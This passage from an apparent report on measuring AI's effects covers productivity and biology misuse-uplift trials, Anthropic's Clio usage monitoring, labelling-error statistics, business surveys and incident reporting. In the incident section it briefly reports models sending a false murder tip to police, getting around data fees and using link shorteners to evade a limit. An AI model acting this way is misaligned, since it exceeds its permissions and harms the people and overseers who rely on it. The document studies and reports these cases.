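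METR is also considering shorter, more intensive experiments on people's own work, possibly with higher pay. Hiring 40 developers for a 40-hour week at $150 an hour would cost $240,000, about three times the total paid to developers in the first trial. Higher pay should mean that fewer developers refuse or withhold tasks. But a week is too short to show how people reorganise their work around AI. Developers who have relied on agents for a year may also have become slower at working without them. A trial would then measure how much they would lose by giving up AI now, which could be more than they gained by adopting it.

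Another option is to randomize people instead of tasks, which gives developers less reason to hold back particular tasks. But METR points out that even more developers may refuse to join. If those who gain most from AI refuse, or join and then quit when they learn they can't use it, the trial will understate the average gain.

In a randomized encouragement study, researchers encourage a random subset of people to use AI and don't forbid anyone from using it. In an invented example, a company offers half of its 400 developers, chosen at random, a month of coaching in coding agents. Afterwards, 80% of the developers offered coaching use agents, compared with 60% of the others, and the group offered coaching finishes 4% more work. If the coaching affected output only by getting more people to use agents, then agents raised the output of the developers it persuaded by an average of 20% (4% ÷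 0.2). If the coaching also raised output in another way, such as by teaching developers to write better tests, 20% is too high.

The estimate leaves out the enthusiasts who would have used agents anyway and who may gain the most. It is also imprecise, because dividing by 0.2 makes the confidence interval five times as wide. An interval of 1% to 7% for the effect of coaching on output becomes 5% to 35% for the effect of agents. Once nearly everyone uses agents, coaching might raise use by only five percentage points and output by 1%, with an interval from −2% to 4%. The interval for the gain from agents would then run from −40% to 80%.

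By that stage, the company would learn more by giving a new model to half its teams a month before the rest. Nobody would have to give up the tools they already use, so few developers are likely to refuse.

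## Testing whether AI helps people do dangerous things

A misuse uplift study compares volunteers with and without AI, like a productivity trial, but researchers can't let anyone attempt the harmful task. They measure performance on a harmless substitute and then have to judge what the results imply about the real task. Much of the best evidence comes from biology, where governments and AI companies worry that a model could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus.

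### The attacker, the task and the comparison

Researchers begin by describing an imagined attacker. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, which reports a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US, recommends writing down the attacker's skills, motives and resources, because these determine what counts as uplift. For a lone amateur, uplift might mean finishing a procedure with poor equipment. Testing uplift for a team of trained scientists would require a different task and different volunteers, and researchers can learn little about such a team from a trial with novices.

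The stand-in task has to be safe even when people make mistakes. It should also resemble something an attacker would need to do, and be hard enough that few people manage it with the internet alone. If most of the comparison group succeeds, AI has little room to help. The Los Alamos team found its own task too easy, and recommends dividing the task into parts that people can attempt separately, so that someone who fails the first part still provides evidence about the others.

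Even a good stand-in task differs from the task it represents. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) gives the example of a model that can spot errors planted in published laboratory procedures. That ability isn't direct evidence that the model could help someone whose experiment has failed.

The comparison group usually has ordinary internet access, since an attacker would have that anyway. Some developers now compare their model with another AI model. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which ten people planned a hypothetical biological task with its new model, Beam, and ten with an existing model, Kimi K3. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory, and the trial was too small for a statistically significant result. Comparing a new model with an existing one can help a developer estimate how much one more release adds to the risk, but it can hide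 a gradual increase. If each new model raises success by 10% over the last, eight releases more than double it, even though each comparison shows only a 10% increase.

Researchers must also decide whether to leave the model's safeguards on. They can test with safeguards on to measure the product as people receive it, or with safeguards off to measure what the model could do for someone who had found a way around them.

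Blind scoring matters even more here than in an office trial, because experts who expect AI to be dangerous may rate a fluent answer as more dangerous than it is.

### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of novices in a physical laboratory, which took place in the summer of 2025. Active Site, a research non-profit, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks that represent steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence.

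Participants received goals but no instructions. They had to find a method, choose the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They could try each task as often as they liked. The AI group had the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally screen conversations. Two couriers collected the samples and mixed the two groups' samples together before other staff measured them.

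The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%).

| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Core task: growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Core task: assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Core task: producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Warm-up: measuring out small volumes | 82% | 78% |
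| Extension: measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |

The p-value for the main outcome was 0.759, far from significant, in a one-sided test that looked only for a benefit from AI.

AI came closest to showing a clear benefit in growing cells (P = 0.059). AI users also finished that task about six days earlier on average. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was larger (80% versus 63%) and statistically significant. But the people who kept attending may differ between the groups, so comparing all participants is more reliable.

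AI users also got further on tasks they didn't finish. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the same people appear in every step and someone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. In a model that accounts for the order of the steps, the probability that AI helped people progress was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

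Both groups of participants rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to think it helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

### Why the headline and the pooled estimate can both be right

After seeing how few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.3 times (0.69 to 2.35).

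These figures are compatible with the headline result, in which the AI group did slightly worse, because that result is based on only nine finishers. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that one or two lucky participants could change it. Two more finishers in the AI group would have raised its rate to 7.8% and put it ahead. The 95% interval for the headline ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so a gain of 1.4 times is well within it.

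A study that counts only completed projects can miss a real benefit from AI. Suppose a project has ten steps, and AI raises the chance of passing each one from 75% to 78%. The chance of passing all ten then rises from 5.6% (0.75^10) to 8.3% (0.78^10), which is about 1.5 times as high. In groups of 77, about four people would finish without AI and six with it, a difference that chance could easily reverse. Examining every step would give researchers far more successes and failures to compare.

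The pooled estimate is therefore the better guess at the size of the effect, but it is weaker evidence that the effect exists. Hong and colleagues built the statistical model after the fact, and it assumes the tasks are similar enough that the cell-growing results tell us a little about the others. The interval also includes the possibilities that AI has no effect or makes people somewhat worse at the tasks. The model gives about an 85% probability that AI helps at all on a typical task, which is suggestive but well short of proof.

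### What the trial could have detected

The trial's size determined how large an effect it could reliably find. Suppose 6.6% of people succeed without AI and 22% succeed with it. With 77 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.066 × 0.934/77 + 0.22 × 0.78/77) ≈ 0.055

or 5.5 percentage points. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual threshold, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors. Here that is 15.4 points, which is exactly the gap between 6.6% and 22%. The one-sided exact test that Hong and colleagues used gives nearly the same answer. So the trial could reliably detect only a rise to roughly 22%, more than three times the base rate.

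Based on pilot simulations, the researchers had expected 18.8% of people to succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. About 75 people per group would have given the trial a 90% chance of detecting that difference. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. The tasks were much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

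A trial would need about 2,500 people per group to detect the 1.3-fold gain in the pooled estimate. It would need fewer with a task that more people can finish, or with progress through the steps as the main outcome. Researchers who measured progress would have to decide beforehand how much partial progress matters to an attacker, who gains little from a project that fails at the last step.

The trial still provides useful evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models. It can't show that they made no difference.

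### What the stored transcripts revealed

One popular explanation for the result was that participants lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing laboratory work and find hard to put into words. If this was the obstacle, better models might not help much. In a study published in November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND checked this explanation against the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models.

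*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) focuses on assembling DNA, the one task on which the AI group did worse. Before starting the hands-on work, participants had to make a choice they could work out entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of them (21%) completed the task, which made the hands-on work look like the main obstacle.

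However, many of the 56 had ordered several options, and only some of these were right. The notebooks showed that 27 people in the AI group used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and four more used the wrong method. That left 29 people with a plan that could have worked. If 12 of those 29 succeeded, the success rate for the hands-on part was as high as 41%. The models had often given wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

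Sixty of the 77 people in the AI group got as far as ordering supplies. If a better model had given all 60 a workable plan and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task, or 32% of the group instead of 16%. This rough estimate is probably too high, because the 29 who arrived at a good plan despite poor advice may also have been the most careful in the laboratory.

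Other findings cast doubt on tacit knowledge as a barrier. Growing cells was expected to depend heavily on it, yet 55% of novices managed it with the internet alone. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues more generally that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on attackers' lack of laboratory experience. But the low completion rates for the other tasks suggest that inexperience still mattered in 2025, at least within eight weeks.

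Stored transcripts are especially valuable because the results of these trials go out of date quickly. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, writes in a post for METR (2026) that the trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. Righetti proposes running a large trial about every six months and using cheaper benchmarks for the models released in between. Between trials, researchers could also give each new model the questions in the old transcripts and have experts mark the answers without knowing which model wrote them. This might take days, and it would show whether new models still make the mistakes that held people back.

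Replaying transcripts can't replace another trial, though. A participant who got a better first answer would have asked a different second question, so the rest of the old conversation wouldn't apply. People also get better at using AI. In 2025, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, even though a photo of a failed experiment might have helped. A correct answer also doesn't show that a novice would follow it, or succeed after following it. Finding that out requires new participants and a new comparison group, since the internet changes too.

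### Why a computer-based study found much more

A study published in the same month as the Active Site trial seems to conflict with it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They describe people with AI as 4.16 times more accurate than people with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly three and a half times, which is still a large gain.

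If AI had raised the odds of success by the same factor in Active Site's laboratory, about 23% of the AI group would have completed the core tasks. The trial had about an 80% chance of detecting an effect that large, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the studies.

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. This is plausible, but the reanalysis showed that the models in the laboratory trial often failed at a step that needed only a computer. In a trial of hacking skills, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026), Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues randomly assigned 157 people to attempt simulated attacks with or without AI. All the work was digital, yet they generally found no significant increase with AI in the share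 of people who completed a whole attack. As in the laboratory, AI helped novices most at the beginning.

The length of the task may therefore matter as much as whether it is physical. Most of the problems in Zhang and colleagues' study had a single answer that a model could supply. The exception was a long design problem, on which people with AI scored slightly lower than people without it (53% versus 58%). Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they had given everyone the key scientific paper, so nobody had to search for it. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, which makes the result hard to interpret.

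The study was also less tightly controlled than the laboratory trial. Forty-seven participants with a scientific or technical background were randomly assigned to one condition, but the other ten alternated between working with and without AI. A few participants found some of the benchmark questions online. These problems probably can't explain a threefold gain, though they make its exact size less certain.

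The results are more worrying because the models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. On one set of problems, the best model scored 60% and the novices with AI scored 42%. The novices would have done better there by copying the model's answers, so a study of people with little practice may underestimate what a more experienced user could do. Safeguards didn't seem to hold the novices back much, since about 90% gave no sign of difficulty with them. In the hacking trial, by contrast, half the people with AI met refusals, and 40% of those needed at least three further attempts.

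It would help to know which short tests predict success in a laboratory. Researchers at the University of Virginia have received $3.4 million to study this, according to the UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*.

### Describing what happens or setting a threshold

Researchers disagree about what such studies should produce. The Los Alamos pilot, published in December 2025, argues that they should produce descriptions. Five of its ten volunteers used OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five used the internet alone. Three volunteers with AI completed the laboratory work at the first attempt, compared with one without it. Even if AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would appear about one time in four.

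The Los Alamos team argues that more participants wouldn't solve the underlying problem, because people vary too much in aptitude and motivation. It prefers to record each mistake and how it happened. While preparing the pilot, for example, the team saw an earlier version of the AI confidently tell people to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. A developer can act on that observation, which a p-value wouldn't have revealed.

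The pilot gives a rule of thumb for the size of the group with AI. If an attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, the group should have about 100 people, because an attacker that persistent could benefit from help that works only 1% of the time. Even with 100 people, researchers would have a 37% chance of never seeing that help work.

Amazon took the opposite approach for a model it was preparing to release, fixing its criteria before collecting data. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), 527 non-experts wrote plans for imaginary chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some never had the model, some had it from the start, and others wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model the next day. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones involved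 AI.

Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material if the model raised a score for both new and revised plans by a statistically significant amount and by at least 10% of the scale. Only the radiological plans met this test, although experts rated at least some of the model's instructions in each of the four fields as expert-level. Amazon then changed the model's training and filters. In a repeat of the study, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

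A threshold gives a developer a reason to act and makes an unwelcome result harder to explain away. But this threshold can easily miss a real effect. Suppose plans are scored from 0 to 10 with a standard deviation of 2, the model truly adds one point, and researchers compare 45 plans written with it to 90 written without it. If they correct for 20 comparisons, they have only about a 40% chance of a significant result. The standard deviation and the number of comparisons are invented for this example. Requiring the same result for revised plans lowers the chance further. A model could also help beginners a great deal with a first draft but add nothing to an existing plan, and so not cross the threshold. Gupta and colleagues found that the two effects went in opposite directions in at least one field.

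The disagreement comes partly from the studies' different purposes. The Los Alamos team wanted to understand how people use AI, and says that nobody yet needs a single yes-or-no answer from this kind of research. Amazon had to decide whether to release a model. A threshold is better for that decision, as long as the developer says in advance what it will do if the result is unclear. The developer could require the upper end of the confidence interval to fall below the level it considers dangerous. Under that rule, mid-2025 models would have passed in the Active Site trial if the dangerous level were a fourfold increase in completing the core tasks, but not if it were a doubling, because the trial's interval extends to 2.62.

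Researchers can use a threshold and also keep detailed records. Active Site registered its main outcome in advance and kept the notebooks and transcripts that later changed how people understood the result.

### Ethics and limits on publication

These studies can create some of the danger they measure. A laboratory trial teaches practical skills to people who didn't have them, and a planning study produces documents that could be harmful if they leaked. Active Site used low-risk materials and never had participants combine the tasks into a complete process. Safety officers supervised the laboratory, and every participant gave informed consent and completed safety training. An ethics board and a biosafety committee approved the work.

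An ethics board mainly protects a trial's participants, so Active Site asked an advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security to assess the risks of publishing the results. The board authorised publication. Two of the trial's funders each had a representative on the advisory board, including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that represents AI companies. Hong and colleagues say that funders had no authority over the design, but a board without funders would be better placed to decide whether to publish results that might embarrass AI companies.

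Zhang and colleagues published overall results and left out operational detail. They argue that hiding the findings would leave governments unprepared for a risk that is changing quickly. Publishing success rates seems right, because an attacker can learn very little from them. It is harder to decide how much to publish about why people failed, since a precise list of a model's mistakes would help developers find dangerous capabilities but could help an attacker avoid those mistakes.

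Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether Amazon's experts scored the attack plans sensibly, but the plans shouldn't be available for anyone to download. Showing the raw records to a small group of reviewers, as with sensitive trial protocols, would help. The original count of 56 correct choices would probably still stand without the second review by SecureBio and RAND.

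## Monitoring how AI systems are used

The conversations that SecureBio and RAND reexamined came from 77 volunteers in a study. Chatbot companies hold far more conversations from ordinary use, which could show what people ask AI to do and how closely they supervise it. But users tell chatbots about their health and their employers' plans, and they may not expect the company's staff to read these messages. There are also far too many messages for people to read. Companies therefore use a language model to read conversations for much of their usage monitoring.

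### How Clio summarises conversations

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the system that Anthropic built for this. Suppose someone in Leeds asks Claude to help word a complaint to a landlord called Mr Hobbs about damp in the bedroom (an invented example). Clio works in six steps:

1. A model extracts features of the conversation, such as its language and the task, and leaves out private details. Here the task becomes "help write a complaint to a landlord".
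2. Clio converts that description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm called k-means then groups conversations whose numbers are close together.
3. Clio drops any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A model reads examples from each remaining group and writes a title and summary, again without private details.
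5. A model checks the summaries and removes any group whose summary still contains something private.
6. Clio sorts the thousands of groups into broader categories and displays them on a map that analysts can explore.

An analyst might learn that 2,300 conversations were about housing complaints and that the number was growing, but would see nothing about Mr Hobbs. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, or a twentieth of a cent each.

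To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew. Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real conversations are probably messier, since people change the subject or never say what they want.

### Privacy against detail

A larger minimum group size protects people better but hides more small groups. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from summaries like Clio's, uses 50 conversations as an example minimum. Suppose one conversation in 50,000 is about a confusing alarm on a home dialysis machine. A sample of one million would contain about 20 of these, so a minimum of 50 would remove the group. The algorithm might instead put the 20 conversations into a larger group about medical equipment, whose summary wouldn't mention dialysis. Anthropic would need a sample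 of 2.5 million to expect 50 conversations about the alarm. It could also lower the minimum, but then a summary might describe so few people that someone could identify them.

Some privacy methods mathematically limit how much anyone can learn about one person from the results. Clio has no such guarantee because it produces free text. It relies instead on several imperfect safeguards. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, no group in the final output contained private information. The safeguards could still fail together, because a model that misses a private detail when writing a summary may also miss it when checking one.

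Anthropic also uses Clio to look for abuse. For this purpose, it switches off the minimum group size and the final check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results to accounts and read conversations flagged for breaking its rules. The claim that nobody reads the conversations therefore applies only when Clio is used for research. In one case, Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts were part of an automated network producing spam.

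### What the largest studies have found

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use Claude. For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations every day instead of during a single week. In its chat products and Cowork, an agent for office tasks, about 35% of conversations were personal on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. Requests for recipes were 2.3 times as frequent at 6 p.m. as on average. The most common outputs were explanations (17% of conversations), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%).

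OpenAI's counterpart is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which also used models to label messages. Its data cover consumer accounts up to mid-2025, so they are already rather old. Messages unrelated to work rose from 53% of the total in June 2024 to 73% a year later. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations, and programming only about 4%.

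In the Economic Index, code and technical work made up about a sixth of conversations, even excluding Claude Code. The two studies are a year apart and use different categories, but the gap is large enough to suggest that neither company's customers are representative of AI users in general.

### What logs show that tests miss

A test can only cover uses that someone has thought of. Clio found groups of people asking Claude to interpret their dreams, model traffic flow or run games of Dungeons & Dragons. It also showed that Anthropic's filters often wrongly flagged monsters' attack statistics in these games as harmful, and often missed sexually explicit material when users asked Claude to translate it.

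Researchers can also use logs to measure how much people delegate to AI. When people used Claude to produce a blog post, the median conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth in Claude's chat products and Cowork, but only one instruction in Claude Code. Some of this difference could be because Claude Code users tend to choose stronger models. But when Anthropic compared only conversations with its Sonnet models, people still left more decisions to Claude in Claude Code, so the product itself probably affects how much they delegate.

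Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines whether users or Claude made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plans, such as which files to change.

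Over those seven months, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent on data analysis and writing documents roughly doubled to about 20%. The number of sessions spent fixing code may still have risen. If total sessions doubled, there would be 38 such sessions at the end for every 33 at the start. The mix of users may also have changed, so the figures don't show that any particular programmer now spends less time fixing code.

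### What logs leave out

The log of the complaint about damp ends when the letter is finished, so it doesn't show whether the tenant sent it or whether Mr Hobbs did anything. Anthropic has the same problem with code, since it can't see whether people use what Claude writes or throw it away. Its study counts a session as a "verified success" if a model judges that the user got what they wanted and there is hard evidence, such as passing tests. By this measure, 15% of sessions with novices succeeded, compared with 28% to 33% for people with at least intermediate expertise. Managers did slightly better than software engineers in sessions that produced code, but the evidence can include the user's confirmation, and managers may be more likely to say they are satisfied.

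A log also doesn't show what would have happened without the AI. The tenant might have written much the same letter without Claude, and estimates of time saved from transcripts, like METR's, depend on a guess about how long the work would have taken without AI. Heavy use doesn't show that a task is important, either. In an Anthropic study of 207,049 research sessions, released in November 2026, data analysis was the main use in 33.7% of Claude sessions, but scientists in a survey ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026).

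Each company sees only its own product. If the town council's clerks switched from Claude to ChatGPT, Anthropic would record a fall in letter-writing and OpenAI a rise, even though the clerks' work hadn't changed. Someone who uses both products appears in the records as two lighter users. The published results of the Clio and ChatGPT studies also leave out business accounts, where much of the paid work presumably happens. Outside researchers can't easily combine the companies' records. Even in a pilot described in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), Anthropic gave three research groups only aggregate data on Claude.

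When people run an open model on their own computers, no AI company receives a log. Download counts are a poor substitute, because one copy might never run and another might serve a thousand employees. People who want to hide their activity have a particular reason to use such models, so company logs probably understate misuse more than they understate ordinary use.

Anthropic has tried to fill some of these gaps by asking users about their work and linking the answers to their usage. The June 2026 edition of the Economic Index covers about 9,700 respondents. About 86% said that Claude had made them faster, but these are self-reports from people who chose to use Claude often and to answer a survey. Only 12% of respondents were women, and about 30% worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of US workers.

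### When the model mislabels conversations

Most of these figures depend on labels from a model, and even a very large sample doesn't correct wrong labels. In the Claude Code study, Anthropic compared the labels with automatic records of each session. The records showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions that the model had labelled as creating or modifying code.

This check is useful, but it covers only one kind of mistake, since it doesn't count sessions that changed code but received some other label. Checking whether a file changed is also much easier than checking whether a user was an expert, because no automatic record of expertise exists.

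Dell and Rambachan drew attention in September 2026 to how such errors carry into later statistics. Suppose 5% of conversations are really about health (the figures are invented). The model recognises 90% of these, and wrongly labels 3% of all other conversations as being about health. The measured share is

0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.03 = 7.35%

With a million conversations, the 95% confidence interval extends only about 0.05 percentage points either side of the measured 7.35%, so the estimate looks very precise even though it is wrong. If the true share then doubles from 5% to 10%, the measured share rises by only 59%, to 11.7%.

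Researchers can correct the figure if they know both error rates. They subtract the false positive rate (3%) and divide by the difference between the true positive rate (90%) and the false positive rate: (0.0735 − 0.03) ÷ (0.90 − 0.03) = 0.05. To learn the error rates, people would normally label a random sample of real conversations, but Clio is meant to avoid this. Researchers could instead use artificial conversations or ones that users have agreed to share, but the model may make different mistakes on them.

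Replacing the labelling model can create a false trend. If a new model reduces the wrong labels in this example from 3% to 1%, the measured share drops from 7.35% to 5.45% even though people ask about health as often as before. This could easily happen, because Tamkin and colleagues plan to keep moving Clio to the latest Claude models. Running the old and new models on the same conversations for a while would show how much of a change comes from the switch.

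Labelling errors also distort comparisons between groups. Suppose novices succeed in 15% of sessions and experts in 30%, the two groups are the same size, and the model mislabels a random fifth of each group. The measured rates would be 18% and 27%, so the gap would shrink from 15 points to nine. Errors can also widen a gap. In the Claude Code study, models judged both expertise and success from the same transcript. If a session that goes smoothly makes the user look more expert, part of the measured advantage of expertise comes from the labelling.

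### When the human reviewers change

People differ in how strict they are, so having them score the conversations doesn't solve the problem. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) studied an AI agent that conducts live video job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. Between March and August 2026, human reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches for problems such as interruptions, delays and frozen video.

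One reviewer scored every batch and worked alone until May 21, when a stricter colleague began scoring roughly half the recordings. On the same batches, the second reviewer's scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower, enough to reduce the overall average by about 0.4 even if the agent hadn't changed. The raw scores flattened after the second reviewer joined, but when Zhang and Esposito adjusted for the reviewers, they found that the agent had improved by 0.53 standard deviations over the period. A manager looking only at the raw average could have concluded that months of repairs had achieved very little.

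The adjustment was possible because both reviewers scored recordings from the same batches, which shows how much stricter one is than the other. If the first reviewer had left on the day the second arrived, nobody could have told whether lower scores came from a stricter reviewer or a worse agent. The method assumes that neither reviewer got harder interviews and that neither became stricter over time.

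Support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues, which supports the finding that the agent got better. The decline doesn't show that the reviewing caused the improvement, because there was no similar agent without reviews to compare against. The agent's reliability also changed between recorded updates. Zhang and Esposito estimate that after about five weeks, the uncertainty in an evaluation is as large as the biggest change they saw from an update, though they call this estimate imprecise.

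### What official surveys add

Company logs contain no information about people who don't use AI, so researchers need surveys to study them, such as the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The survey represents all US nonfarm businesses with employees, and the Bureau publishes results every two weeks (*Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release*, 2026).

The U.S. Census Bureau has changed the AI question in its business survey twice in about a year. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) compares the wordings. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in "producing goods or services" in the last two weeks. It then asked about use in "any of its business functions", which also covers tasks such as bookkeeping. Since October 19, 2026, it has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly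 called AI. This second change followed a September 2026 executive order requiring federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". Agencies have followed the order unevenly, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

| Period | What the survey asked about | Businesses answering yes |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | AI in producing goods or services | About 10% |
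| November 3 to 16, 2025 | AI in any business function | 17.3% |
| September 21 to October 4, 2026 | AI in any business function | 24.6% |
| October 5 to 18, 2026 | "Super Intelligence" in any business function | 24.2% |
| October 19 to November 1, 2026 | "Super Intelligence" in any business function | 25.0% |

The first figure comes from Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, and the other four come from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Most of the apparent jump in adoption across the five figures at the end of 2025 came from the broader question. The rise from 17.3% to 24.6% is more trustworthy because the wording stayed the same.

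The effect of the new name is harder to judge, but it doesn't seem to have changed the share of businesses answering yes by much. The survey rotates through six groups of about 200,000 businesses, and each group answers every 12 weeks, so the best comparison is with the same group's previous answers. In the first two rounds with the new wording, the share answering yes was 2.4 and 2.6 percentage points higher than 12 weeks before. In the four rounds before that, the increase was between 2.1 and 3.2 points.

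The renaming may still have confused some people. The share of businesses that said they did not know whether they used AI rose to 13.9%, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026), though nobody has established that the renaming caused this. The Census Bureau could have tested it by randomly giving half the businesses the old wording for one round.

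Other sources give much higher figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) found that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product by September 2026. It appears to use data from the payments company Ramp, whose customers may not resemble other businesses.

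Part of the difference may come from the size of the firms. In the Census survey, about 41% of businesses with at least 250 employees used AI in October 2026, compared with 23% of those with one to four, so a sample with more large firms will produce a higher adoption rate. The result also depends on whether firms or employees are counted. Suppose an area has 90 firms with five employees each, of which 22% use AI, and ten firms with 500 employees each, of which 40% do. Then 24% of firms use AI, but 39% of employees work for one that does.

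A survey can in principle count every vendor's products, as well as open models that a company runs on its own machines. But the person who fills it in may not know that colleagues use chatbots through personal accounts. A yes-or-no answer also doesn't measure how much a business uses AI. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, executives' own use averaged only 1.5 hours a week. A bakery that translated one email and a law firm that drafts every contract with AI would both answer yes to the Census Bureau. Anthropic's logs could show the difference, but only if both businesses used Claude.

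## Collecting incident reports and estimating rates

Logs and surveys can show how much people use AI, but they rarely record whether anyone came to harm. Incident reports are meant to document such harm. An incident is an event in which the use or behaviour of an AI system caused harm or nearly did. One detailed report can be enough to reveal a new kind of failure, but estimating how common it is takes more information, which most reporting systems don't collect.

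### Public databases and their dependence on news

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, runs the AI Incident Database, which accepts submissions from anyone. Its editors group news stories and other documents about the same event into one incident. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an automated monitor that searches the world's news for AI incidents and for hazards, meaning events that could have led to harm. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort the AI Incident Database's entries by type of risk and severity. This makes the entries easier to analyse but adds no incidents, so a trend that appears in both the tracker and the database counts as only one piece of evidence.

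All three depend heavily on what journalists choose to cover. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed several kinds of model behaviour on real websites. Headlines focused on a false tip about a murder. The paper also described models getting around data fees and using link-shortening services to evade a limit, but these were less newsworthy.

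Journalists also make mistakes that can end up in incident databases. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP, lists the White House among the organisations affected, but Anthropic wrote that it had briefed the White House about the cases. A database editor working only from the news story could wrongly record the White House as a victim.

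News interest fades, too. A newspaper may cover the first lawyer who cites a court case that a chatbot invented, but not the five-hundredth. The number of database entries could then fall while the problem spreads.

### What companies must report

Mandatory reports should depend less on what interests journalists. The main rules for AI are European and American.

| Rule | Who reports what | Deadline | Recipient | Start date |
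|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, report serious incidents | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Market surveillance authority of the country where it happened | August 2, 2026 in the original Act |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk report serious incidents and possible remedies | Without undue delay | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | August 2, 2025 |
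| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models report critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | January 1, 2026 |
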